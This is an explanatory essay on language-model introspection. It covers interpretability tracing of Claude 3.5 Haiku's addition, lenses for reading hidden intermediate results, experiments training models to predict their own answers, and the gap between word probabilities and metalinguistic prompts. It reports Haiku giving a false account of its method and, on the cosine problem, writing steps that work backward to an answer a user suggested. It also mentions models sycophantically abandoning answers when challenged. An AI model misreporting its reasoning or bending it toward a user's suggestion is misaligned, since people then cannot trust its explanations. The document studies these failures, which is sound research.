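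Models that agreed with themselves more often were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94 on the four collections. This time agreement isn't defined in terms of accuracy, although two correct answers always agree. For individual questions, agreement helped predict whether the direct answer was right even after Bottman and colleagues controlled for variation among ten repeated answers. So comparing the answers can reveal some errors that a model makes confidently every time.

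The result depends on what counts as the same answer. On DROP, a dataset with mostly numerical answers, the correlation was 0.86 when the scorer treated "five" and "5" as the same. It fell to 0.37 and was no longer statistically significant when a stricter scorer treated them as different.

Whether the answers agree also depends on how the question is split. Llama 3.3 70B correctly placed the birthplace of the sculptor Eutychides in Greek mythology when asked directly. When asked in steps, it named the city as Sicyon, then answered "What is Sicyon a part of?" with "Corinthia", the region around it. The second step left out the word "mythology", so the steps were no longer equivalent to the direct question. Questions with more steps can be split in more ways, which gives more answers to compare. *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs* (Bottman and Richardson, 2026) uses the question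 of who was First Lady when World War II ended, which splits into finding the date, the president and the president's wife. Merging either neighbouring pair of steps, both or neither gives four routes, which should all lead to the same woman.

The twelve models had to answer in a few words, so the objection about limited computation applies to them. Bottman and colleagues connect such failures with evidence from inside networks that an intermediate result can emerge too late for the next step. They also tested five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.6. For these, they took the two steps from each model's own chain of thought instead of from human annotators, and replaced one of the four collections with a set of school maths problems. Disagreements remained, and on every collection except DROP they still helped to predict errors beyond what repeated sampling revealed. One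 of the models, Cogito v2.1, was asked whom the female star of *Gone with the Wind* married. Its reasoning identified the star as Vivien Leigh, but its direct answer was Clark Gable, her co-star. When asked the second step with her name filled in, it listed her two husbands. Too few layers is unlikely to explain that contradiction, because the model had already written down the intermediate result.

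## What a model computes and what it says it computed

The tests described so far compare a model's outputs with one another, so they don't show how the model produced them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the calculation behind two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers could therefore compare the model's description of its method with the method itself. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but they found a different method inside the network.

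### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The network splits the problem into parallel paths, one of which estimates the size of the sum. On this path, activity that represents a number in the high fifties leads to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92. A feature here is a pattern of activity that tends to appear with one recognisable thing, such as numbers ending in 9.

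Another path handles only the last digits, 6 and 9. A feature for that pair works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The network then combines this result with its estimate of the whole sum. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate of 92 is precise enough to pick 95 over 85 or 105. The tens digit comes from the estimate, so the network doesn't have to carry anything.

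| Haiku's account | What Lindsey and colleagues traced |
|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15 | a lookup from final digits 6 and 9 to a sum ending in 5 |
| carry the 1 | no corresponding step |
| 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | an estimate of the whole sum, near 92 |
| 95 | size and last digit combine to give 95 |

The account is partly right, because Haiku did use a memorised fact about 6 and 9, as many people do. But nothing in the trace corresponds to the carrying or the separate sum of the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the 95 in the conversation itself, in case the model had used another method there, and found the same features.

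### What the trace rests on

The evidence comes from an attribution graph, which maps the features that contributed to an output and the connections between them. Because single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for part of the network, with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature drives each later one, discarded the weak connections and grouped related features by hand. To see what the arithmetic features respond to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active.

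A graph of the substitute model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers also intervened on Haiku. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. Suppressing the final 9 instead gave 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2. Suppressing features can evidently weaken one path without much effect on the other, though the answer's last digit doesn't always follow a simple rule.

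The lookup feature also helps with tasks that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps Haiku predict the year 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The substitute doesn't reproduce the network exactly, so each graph contains error nodes, which stand for activity that nobody can interpret. The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns that determine how information moves between tokens; they take them as given. These gaps matter more for the carrying step missing from the graph, which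 could in principle be in the unexplained part, than for the two paths, which the interventions support directly.

Other models seem to add in a similar way, though researchers disagree about the details. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced arithmetic in several models to a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each apply a simple rule, such as responding when a number falls within a certain range. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits for separate digit positions. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same addition mechanism for months, weekdays and clock times. That mechanism runs several computations in parallel, and only their combined results identify a single answer. None of these mechanisms resembles the column method that children learn.

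### Is there a carry after all?

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in the activations of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. Linear probes could recover the carry at each digit. But that doesn't show that the model uses it, since a network that represents both numbers already has the information needed to compute the carry.

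To test whether the model uses the carry, Dalton paired problems with different carries into one column, chosen so that changing the carry should alter only one digit of the answer. One technique swapped a learned part of the activations between the two problems. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer 12.5% of the time in the finished model and 1.6% at an earlier stage of training. Replacing the activations entirely never produced it. Dalton points out that the carry may be spread across the network in a form these techniques miss, but so far there is no good evidence that the model uses a carry as the schoolbook method does.

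A model that writes "carry the 1" before it answers, however, may rely on those words. When Dalton stopped the finished model from attending to its own written statements about carrying, its later predictions changed more than when he blocked randomly chosen statements. Haiku wrote "carry the 1" after it had answered, so those words can't have helped produce the 95.

A model can also misreport its computation when it writes the steps before the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked the answer out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it got this figure by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's written steps ended at those. On a problem that needed the square root of 64, which Haiku can calculate, it found 8 whatever answer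 they suggested.

### Results that stay inside the network

A model can also hold an intermediate result that it never writes down. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku identifies Texas and then retrieves its capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". They also found a memorised connection between the two cities, which appears in the graph as a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

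They confirmed the route through Texas by changing it. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. They then found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If the direct route alone had determined the answer, this change should have made no difference.

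Haiku also computes intermediate results in arithmetic. It correctly completes (4 + 5) * 3 with 27. The features for 4 + 5 make 9 a more likely output, while other features activate because a multiplication follows and pass the 9 on to the next step. Compositional tests are meant to detect this sort of internal result from outside the model.

Some hidden results are words the model plans to write later. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted planned words into 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. They found such plans in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their features miss some plans or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

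### Reading the hidden result

Attribution graphs take a lot of work, and researchers have simpler ways to read an intermediate result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey them. One is the logit lens. The network's last step multiplies the final activations by a matrix W_U to obtain a logit for every token. The logit lens applies that step early, to the activations h_ℓ at layer ℓ:

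logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

The result is roughly the prediction that the network would make if it stopped at that layer. This tends to reveal the word that comes next, and "Texas" is never the next word in the Dallas prompt. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for this. It measures how a small change at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones, and averages the effect over many prompts. The average is a matrix J_ℓ, and the lens reads

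p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm rescales the activations and softmax is the formula that turns logits into probabilities. For each word, as Anthropic explains, the lens finds the activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word at some point in the future. It therefore picks out what the model "could talk about, if asked".

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, illustrates the idea with the question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The open model Qwen answers correctly without writing anything about spiders. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, concludes that there is compelling evidence that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory during a forward pass, and that the lens will probably be a useful but limited tool in practice. According to Barez and colleagues, the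 lens reads only single tokens and works best in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Another technique, Patchscopes, uses the model itself to interpret activations. An experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces the activations at the question mark with those under study. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming what the inserted activations represent.

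### How often models use the hidden result

All these techniques show what someone can read out of a network, but only a swap, which replaces one representation with another, shows whether the network uses it. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports the most thorough swaps, in a network that runs the same layers several times, on chains of ten linked facts. Replacing the representation of one entity in a chain with that of another changed the next two entities to match in 81.3% to 97.9% of cases, and also steered the final answer. As a control, inserting a representation of the same entity that the network had reached by a different route left the answer unchanged more than 98% of the time, so the effect evidently came from changing the entity rather than from disturbing the network. A network that repeats its layers is well suited to long chains, so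 these rates probably don't carry over to ordinary models.

Ordinary models compute unwritten intermediate steps less reliably. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports evidence that they can do so even when the prompt doesn't state the relation. After examples that pair a city with its country's capital, such as Lausanne with Bern, a model given Oshawa first represents Canada and then answers "Ottawa". A few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, are mainly responsible for identifying the country.

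When models get such questions wrong, the hidden results are often weaker. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) finds with Patchscopes that entities further along the chain are readable less often in wrong answers than in right ones. A result can also be present in a form that the next step can't use. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces a model's representation of the linking entity with one taken from a simpler question about the same entity, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. The paper concludes that models learn to combine facts as their representations of an entity in different contexts become alike. This would explain how a model can know both facts and still fail to connect them.

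How often models reason through a hidden step depends on the model and the question. Shortcuts, such as the one from Dallas to Austin, can operate alongside this reasoning, so a correct answer doesn't establish which route produced it.

### Reporting a value and reporting a procedure

If someone asked Haiku which state it had in mind when it answered "Austin", "Texas" would be true, because the swap shows that Haiku used that value. If they asked for the last digit of 6 + 9, "five" would match a value the network computed on the way to 95. Yet Haiku's account of how it added the numbers is false in the part about carrying. A model can correctly report an intermediate value it used while misdescribing its method. Reporting a value and reporting a procedure are therefore separate abilities, and success at one is poor evidence of the other.

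A plausible reason for the difference is that later layers must be able to read an intermediate result such as "Texas" to use it, whereas the network can carry out a procedure without representing that procedure. Results from the Jacobian lens suggest that some intermediate results take a form that can also influence what the model says. Haiku's procedure of estimating the size while looking up the last digit depends on which features drive which others, and there need not be any activity in the network that represents it.

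Procedures do produce intermediate values, though. Haiku's method produces an estimate near 92, which the schoolbook method doesn't. If a model could answer "about 92" when asked for its first rough estimate, and did so more reliably than a model that made up a plausible estimate, it would be reporting a value its method really produced, even if it couldn't describe the whole method.

Correct reports of values need the same caution, because a model can get "Texas" by working out again which state Dallas is in, with no access to its earlier activity. The swap can distinguish this from a report of the internal value. If an experimenter replaces Texas with California inside the network and then asks the model which state it was using, re-answering gives "Texas" and a report of the internal value gives "California". The question has to come before the model names a capital, since the model could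 otherwise infer the state from "Sacramento". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* applies similar logic to concepts that experimenters inject.

### Whether Haiku was describing itself at all

Haiku may have been justifying its answer rather than reporting how it got there. People who ask "how did you get that?" about a sum usually want to see why the answer is right. Training text contains many explanations of addition, often in the first person, that mention carrying the one. A model that has learned from such text will give the same explanation however it computed the sum. Haiku's reply works well as a justification, since the steps do lead to 95.

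This reading fits Lindsey and colleagues' diagnosis that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations, but learned to add through adjustments to its weights that came with no description. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) raises a similar doubt about a less technical request, asking whether Gemini 1.5 Pro's description of its "creative process" after writing a short poem about elephants counts as introspection. People also often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions, as Nisbett and Wilson found (cited in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, 2026).

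On this reading, Haiku wasn't wrong about itself, but only because it didn't report anything about itself. The addition case is then also weaker evidence that Haiku can't do so, because a model that gives the textbook explanation when asked an ambiguous question might answer a clearer one more accurately.

An experimenter could specify that the question is about what happened inside the network, not how one ought to add, but this would only partly help. A model might then repeat what it has read about neural networks, and models trained since March 2025 may well have read about the 36 + 59 example. Even a correct answer might therefore be no evidence that a model has access to its own workings.

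To rule out both textbook knowledge and recitation, a question needs a correct answer that varies between occasions in a way the visible text doesn't reveal. The cosine and square root problems partly meet this requirement, because the correct answer to "Did the answer I suggested affect yours?" should be yes for the cosine and no for the square root. But a second model could guess both answers, because the cosine is hard to calculate and the square root is easy.

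The two routes from Dallas to Austin would allow a stricter test. An experimenter could suppress the Texas features on a random half of trials and disturb unrelated features equally strongly on the other half, so that the model couldn't succeed just by detecting a disturbance. The experimenter would keep only the trials in which the model still answered "Austin". Suppression makes that answer less likely, so the experimenter would also drop trials at random from the larger group until both groups were the same size. The experimenter would then ask the model whether it had reached "Austin" by way of Texas. The conversation would look the same in every trial, so neither an outside observer nor a model relying on textbook knowledge could beat 50%.

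## Training models to predict properties of their own answers

In a paper released in October 2024 and published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict features of their own answers. They also trained other models on the same examples to serve as outside observers. The models predicted their own answers better than the observers did, which the researchers took as evidence of privileged access. Critics have mostly accepted the measurements but disputed what explains them.

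### The questions and the training

Each direct question was a short task, such as continuing a sentence or choosing between two business decisions. The indirect question quoted the task after the words "Suppose you were asked the following" and asked about one feature of the answer.

| Direct question | Direct answer | Indirect question | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next country after Laos, Peru, Fiji | Togo | Second character? | o |
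| Next number after 1, 4, 6 | 2 | Odd or even? | even |
| Source of the oxygen from photosynthesis: A water, B oxygen, C carbon dioxide, D carbon monoxide | A | Either B or D? | no |
| "We can increase our prices." A "Do this!", B "Unnecessary" | A | The more wealth-seeking option? | yes |

The researchers avoided the plain question "What would your output be?" and also ruled out chain of thought. Suppose a model is asked for the second letter of the animal it would add to the list "Fish, Dog, Panda". If it can write out its reasoning, it can write "Lion" and then copy the "i". Without written reasoning, it has to work out both the animal and its second letter before it writes anything.

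The researchers recorded each model's direct answers at temperature 0 in separate conversations, then fine-tuned the model to reply to the indirect questions with the features of those answers. Training made one pass through about 30,000 examples from six datasets: Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries, lists of colours, science questions, and dilemmas about wealth and about power. The main tests used six others: sentences from stories, lists of animals, lists of English words, exam questions, and dilemmas about short-term gain and about self-preservation. Most of the test sets closely resemble a training set, so the tests measure whether the skill transfers to new content more than whether it transfers to new kinds of question.

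They calculated the baseline score, which comes from always guessing the most common answer, separately for each model, dataset and feature. This baseline is fairly demanding, because identifying the most common answer requires seeing the model's answers.

Before training, the models were roughly at the baseline. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the unseen datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. These averages mix yes-or-no questions with questions about letters and words, so random guessing would score well below 49.4%. The gains varied a lot by feature. GPT-4o's accuracy on the second character rose from 19.0% to 49.8%, but its accuracy on the third word rose only from 7.4% to 8.8%, no better than the baseline.

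Some of the improvement probably came from fewer refusals rather than better self-knowledge. Before training, the models refused about half of the indirect questions, often saying that a language model can't predict what it would have said, and the scoring counted refusals as wrong. After training, they nearly always answered. Binder also explained in online replies to readers that accuracy has a ceiling below 100% because OpenAI's models don't always give the same answer twice, even at temperature 0.

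### Forecasting oneself and forecasting another model

The more important comparison is between models that have had the same training. Binder and colleagues first trained Llama 70B to predict properties of its own answers. This slightly changed its direct answers, so they used the trained Llama's answers to train GPT-4o to make the same predictions about Llama. GPT-4o therefore learned from the same behaviour it later had to predict, with as many examples as Llama and the same mix of tasks.

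On the unseen datasets, Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the stronger model in general, so a lack of ability doesn't explain its lower score. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted them correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4 also had an advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

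More training examples apparently would not have let GPT-4o catch up. Its accuracy in predicting Llama's answers was 30.8% after 1,000 examples, 35.2% after 10,000 and 35.1% after 30,000. The last figure is higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison, but still more than 13 points below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself. Rewording the questions also made little difference. They called the other model's response "your response", which might have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, but replacing "you" with "another model" raised its accuracy on GPT-4 only from 34.9% to 35.7%. GPT-4's accuracy in predicting itself was 48.6%.

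The comparison rules out explanations that rely only on what both models have, such as general knowledge of how language models behave or simple patterns in the 30,000 examples. The comparison is weaker evidence that no outsider could do better. *Strangers to Themselves* criticises using an imitator trained on a finite set of examples, and argues that comparing a model with the behaviour of other models is a stronger control. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

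### Self-simulation or re-answering

Binder and colleagues speculate that the network uses self-simulation, working out "Fuji" internally and then extracting the "u". They present this only as speculation because they studied the models' behaviour without looking inside them.

Readers who discussed the paper online had a simpler explanation. Suppose a trained model is asked what the third letter of its response would be if it were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. The model may treat this as a question about the third letter of the next country in the list. It would then be answering the original question with an added spelling step, which requires no information about itself. This resembles naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton".

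If the critics are right, the advantage in self-prediction is unsurprising, because a model's answer to a reworded question will tend to resemble its answer to the original. One critic gives the example of splitting a dataset in two and fitting a linear and a logistic regression to each half. The two linear models might well agree with each other more than with either logistic model, but that wouldn't show that linear regression is introspective.

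Binder replied that untrained models mostly lack this supposedly obvious advantage. With few exceptions, their predictions fit their own answers hardly any better than they fit other models' answers. If an indirect question were just a rewording of the direct one, a model shouldn't need thousands of examples to handle it. The critics answered that training might teach models to treat it as a rewording, and that untrained models attempt something more complicated and get confused.

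In an appendix, Binder and colleagues scored every model's forecasts against the direct answers of every model in the study. These scores bear on this disagreement because they show which model's answers a model predicts after it is trained on the answers of a different one.

| Model | Trained to forecast | Forecasts that fit the target's answers | Forecasts that fit its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
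| GPT-4o | itself | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 70B | 32% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | 37% | 46% |
| Llama 70B | itself | 49% | 49% |
| Llama 70B | GPT-4o | 37% | 45% |
| Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 | 34% | 48% |

After training on 30,000 examples of Llama's answers, GPT-4o still made predictions that matched its own answers better than Llama's. Llama predicted its own answers about as well after training on GPT-3.5's answers as after training on its own. The training therefore seems mostly to teach models how to do the task, while the particular answers come from the model's own processing of the quoted question. This is what we would expect if models re-answer the question, and it would explain why extra examples stopped helping GPT-4o predict Llama's answers.

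Self-simulation can also explain these figures. A model that lacks a good picture of another model might use itself as a stand-in, much as Binder thinks people do when they guess how someone else will act. Under either explanation, the gap between self-prediction and cross-prediction is harder to interpret, because the outside models partly kept giving their own answers instead of making the best possible use of the examples. The 17-point gap for Llama may therefore overstate how much about Llama is hidden from other models.

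The two accounts describe nearly the same computation. They differ over whether the network represents "Fuji" as what it would say or simply as the answer, and the second letter is "u" either way. Telling them apart requires a case in which the model's actual answer differs from the one it reaches by working on the quoted question. For example, one could train a model to repeat the last animal whenever a list of animals opens a conversation, but to continue the list normally when it appears inside a longer prompt. A model that re-answers the question would then forecast the ordinary next animal, while one that represents its own response to the bare list would forecast the repetition. On ethical dilemmas that Naphade and colleagues gave to GPT-5.2, the model's forecasts were closer to its later, reasoned choices than its immediate answers were, which hints at something beyond re-answering.

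Binder has also argued that the minimal strategy might count as introspection. A person can learn about their own values by imagining a runaway trolley and noticing whether they would pull the lever. Similarly, a model that works out what it would say about introducing subscription fees, and recognises the choice as wealth-seeking, has reached a true conclusion about its own tendencies. Working out what it would name as the capital of France would not reveal such a tendency, because almost any model would give the same answer.

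This is a reasonable defence of the information re-answering can provide, but it doesn't settle whether re-answering counts as introspection. Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from training data alone, and re-answering can meet that definition. Singh and colleagues also require second-order computation, and note that using a hidden state isn't enough. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its hidden states too, and nobody takes this as evidence that it introspects on them.

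In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey attributes a model's advantage in predicting its own answers to its learned abstractions, not to explicit awareness, and prefers the term "self-modeling". He also finds Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection too weak because it doesn't exclude what a model could infer by reading its own outputs. His explanation is compatible with both self-simulation and re-answering, which a higher self-prediction score can't distinguish. His explanation also resembles an objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself.

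All of these readings leave open why training helps so much. One possibility is that without this training, models compute their answer too late. A model can only extract a letter from "Fuji" if it computes the word before the last layers. Ackerman, in *Introspection in LLMs*, speculates that training moves the choice of response to earlier layers, so that later layers can work on it. This would fit Binder's account of GPT-3.5, which can reproduce its own answers fairly well but struggles to extract a feature from them.

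### Forecasts as probabilities

In the example of the model that names a cat, a bear or a bat, a well-calibrated forecast of the second letter puts 70% on "a". For each prompt, training gave the models a single reply, the feature of their answer at temperature 0, rather than such percentages. A model that had learned only to produce the likeliest feature might therefore put nearly 100% on "a".

To measure calibration, Binder and colleagues sampled the models 20 times at temperature 1 on each of 1,000 prompts not seen in training. They grouped the features by how often they occurred in the direct answers, and calculated how far the predicted probabilities were from the actual ones. The table gives the average distance in percentage points, so lower is better.

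| Feature | GPT-4o on itself | Llama on GPT-4o | Llama on itself | GPT-4o on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 6.2 | 22.7 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Second character | 12.5 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| Ethical stance | 6.9 | 42.4 | 25.3 | 19.5 |
| Among given options | 11.9 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 17.0 |

Self-prediction was better calibrated in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Llama's ethical stance, where the outsider was closer and Llama did no better than it had without training. The models also did well on their second and third most likely answers. For GPT-4o's second characters, the distance was 22.1 points for the most likely answer, 4.5 for the second and 3.8 for the third. The smaller distances are weaker evidence of good calibration, because a second most likely answer can't have a probability above 50%, nor a third above 33%, which leaves less room for error.

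In a comment on a post about introspection, Binder pointed out that the forecasts track the probabilities even of answers the model doesn't end up choosing, which he thinks suggests an internal process that takes those probabilities into account. One of the paper's online critics conceded that the calibration results shifted their view a little but still saw a simpler explanation. You can estimate how often a black box produces numbers ending in 7 by drawing many numbers and checking the last digits, without understanding anything about the box. Sampling a re-answering model 20 times and checking the letters would work the same way.

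Even a single forward pass could produce calibrated forecasts by re-answering, because a network may hold several candidate answers at once. If the middle layers represent cat, bear and bat at different strengths and later layers find the second letter of each, the probabilities of the letters will follow from those of the animals. Calibration is therefore good evidence against the models reciting a single stored answer, but it doesn't distinguish self-simulation from re-answering. A test that asks a model for its second most likely answer would be harder to pass by re-answering, which leads to the most likely one. Binder says the team began such experiments but stopped them too early to have data.

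### After the answers change

A model might also have memorised facts about its own habits, in which case its forecasts should go out of date when the habits change. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to forecast itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 direct answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no indirect questions. This changed some of GPT-4o's answers to other prompts, and the researchers tested its forecasts on those prompts. Suppose it used to continue a list with "lion" and now continues it with "zebra". When it is asked to predict the second letter of its continuation, "e" fits its new behaviour and "i" fits the old.

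GPT-4o's forecasts matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time, its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, and neither roughly 43% of the time. Fine-tuning can make a model's answers less varied and so easier to forecast, but correcting for this barely changed the result (36.3% for new behaviour and 21.3% for old). The averages were 33.6% and 12.2% for GPT-4, and 30.4% and 19.5% for Llama 70B.

On yes-or-no questions, every forecast has to match either the model's old answer or its new one. GPT-4o's forecasts matched the new answer in 76% of the ethical dilemmas and 66% of the questions about given options. Llama's matched it in 61% of the dilemmas but only 30% of the questions about options, where most forecasts matched the old answer. The paper describes the results for GPT-3.5 as weaker too, but its percentages for that model are identical to those from before and after the original training,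 apparently by mistake, so they can't count as evidence.

The GPT-4o result is hard to explain by memorised facts, since the model had never been given a correct forecast of its new behaviour. But the result doesn't distinguish self-simulation from re-answering, because the fine-tuned weights process both the direct and the indirect question. After fine-tuning, a re-answering model would generate "zebra" internally for both questions and report the "e" without detecting any change in itself. Lindsey's reading also fits the result, because the abstractions behind the answers change along with the answers.

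### Long answers and other kinds of self-knowledge

The forecasts got much worse when they concerned later parts of an answer. These are the accuracies after training:

| Feature | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First character | 58.4% | 62.1% | 63.7% | 41.9% |
| Second character | 49.3% | 57.6% | 47.7% | 32.4% |
| Third character | 38.7% | 48.4% | 30.0% | 23.6% |
| First word | 61.6% | 41.6% | 67.3% | 45.6% |
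| Second word | 15.1% | 13.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Third word | 8.6% | 8.0% | 6.1% | 3.1% |

We would expect the drop after the first word if the network has to compute its answer in order to describe it. When it answers directly, it writes the first word and reads it back before choosing the second, but to predict a property of its answer it would have to do all of this internally. Later words may also be harder to guess by any method, so the drop suggests this explanation but doesn't prove it.

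Binder and colleagues also tested features that depend on a whole text, such as the name of the main character in a story the model would write, the length of its answer, or whether its review of a film would be positive. Most models failed to beat the baseline. One of the online critics had proposed longer responses as a better test of introspection than single letters. Someone who knows they dislike violent films can predict, without writing a review, that they would pan a slasher film, so a model with a general picture of itself should be able to do the same. The failures suggest that these models lacked such a picture or couldn't use it without writing anything down. The results are equally consistent with self-simulation and re-answering, because both require the network to work through the answer. Binder thinks the models may have lacked the computation for this in a single forward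 pass, and that later models could do better.

Training on properties didn't make the models better at other tests of self-knowledge either. As a control, the researchers trained a second copy of GPT-4o on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, so that it could learn the format without having to predict its own answers. They then tested both copies and the original GPT-4o on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which measures what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. The self-prediction copy scored 48%, the control 49% and the original 47%. The one clear gain was on a part of the dataset that asks models to predict their own tokens, a task very close to the training, where the self-prediction copy scored 41% and the others 26%. The self-prediction copy showed no real improvement at coordinating with copies of itself, which requires guessing what another copy would choose.

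Sycophancy is a more practical case. Models tend to go along with the user, for instance by giving up an answer when asked "Are you sure?", and a model that could predict this could warn people about it. Binder and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether "Are you sure?" would change its answer, whether an opinion in the prompt would, and whether its answer to a question would be correct. The original model, the control and the self-trained copy all scored between 47% and 55%, and the training did not help significantly.

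*Would this change your answer?* later compared self-prediction with cross-prediction on a related task. Two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, learned to judge claims about how their own answers and each other's would change if the prompt were different. Each model improved considerably at judging claims about itself, but the other model judged those claims just as well. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the earlier study, also had almost no advantage in predicting itself, so model size may matter as much as the kind of question.

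## Word probabilities compared with answers to questions about them

Llama 70B predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o predicted them, but differences in the two models' training data or design might explain part of the gap. Researchers in linguistics have made a similar comparison using outside models that are nearly identical to the model being predicted. They ask about the probabilities of words and sentences, and don't train the models to predict themselves.

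### Why language is a good test case

Anyone who has an open model's weights can read the probability of every possible next token. An experimenter can look up the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote those words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. The second method uses a metalinguistic prompt, a question about language asked in place of reading the probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, point out that if a model did this task perfectly, each word's probability would be the same with either method.

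The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Researchers usually add up logarithms instead:

log P(w_1 … w_N) = Σ_n log P(w_n | w_1 … w_{n−1})

Word probabilities are a more detailed ground truth than a single greedy answer, because they show how strongly a model favours one option over another.

Word probabilities are indirect evidence of what a model knows about grammar. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain that a sentence's probability depends both on whether it is grammatical and on how likely anyone is to express that thought. GPT-2, a small early model, gave a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs,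 such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", which express the same thought and differ in one grammatical feature. When Hu and colleagues tested models on such pairs, the grammatical sentence got the higher probability about 80% of the time. When they instead compared grammatical and ungrammatical sentences drawn at random from the whole set, even their best probability-based score ranked the grammatical one higher at most 75% of the time.

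This caution applies only to questions about grammar. If the question is which of two sentences the model is more likely to produce, the right answer is by definition the one with the higher probability.

### Agreement falls as the question gets further from prediction

Hu and Levy compared the two methods on four tasks:

| Task | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" (wings) | 384 simple sentences, 222 news texts |
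| Choose between two words | "The archer released the" (arrow or interview) | 395 pairs |
| Judge one sentence | Is "Every child has studied" good English? | 735 pairs, one sentence at a time |
| Compare two sentences | Is "has studied" or "have studied" better? | the same 735 pairs |

They tested three sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and OpenAI's curie-001, davinci-002 and davinci-003. They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models. Besides reading the probabilities, they used three kinds of prompt. The simplest gave the question and then the text, another phrased the question as an instruction to a writing assistant, and the most complex gave the text first and the question last.

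Reading the word probabilities gave the most accurate answers in nearly every comparison. The correlation between these probabilities and the model's answers to questions about them generally weakened as the question moved away from ordinary next-word prediction, both from the simple question to the complex one and from predicting a word to comparing sentences.

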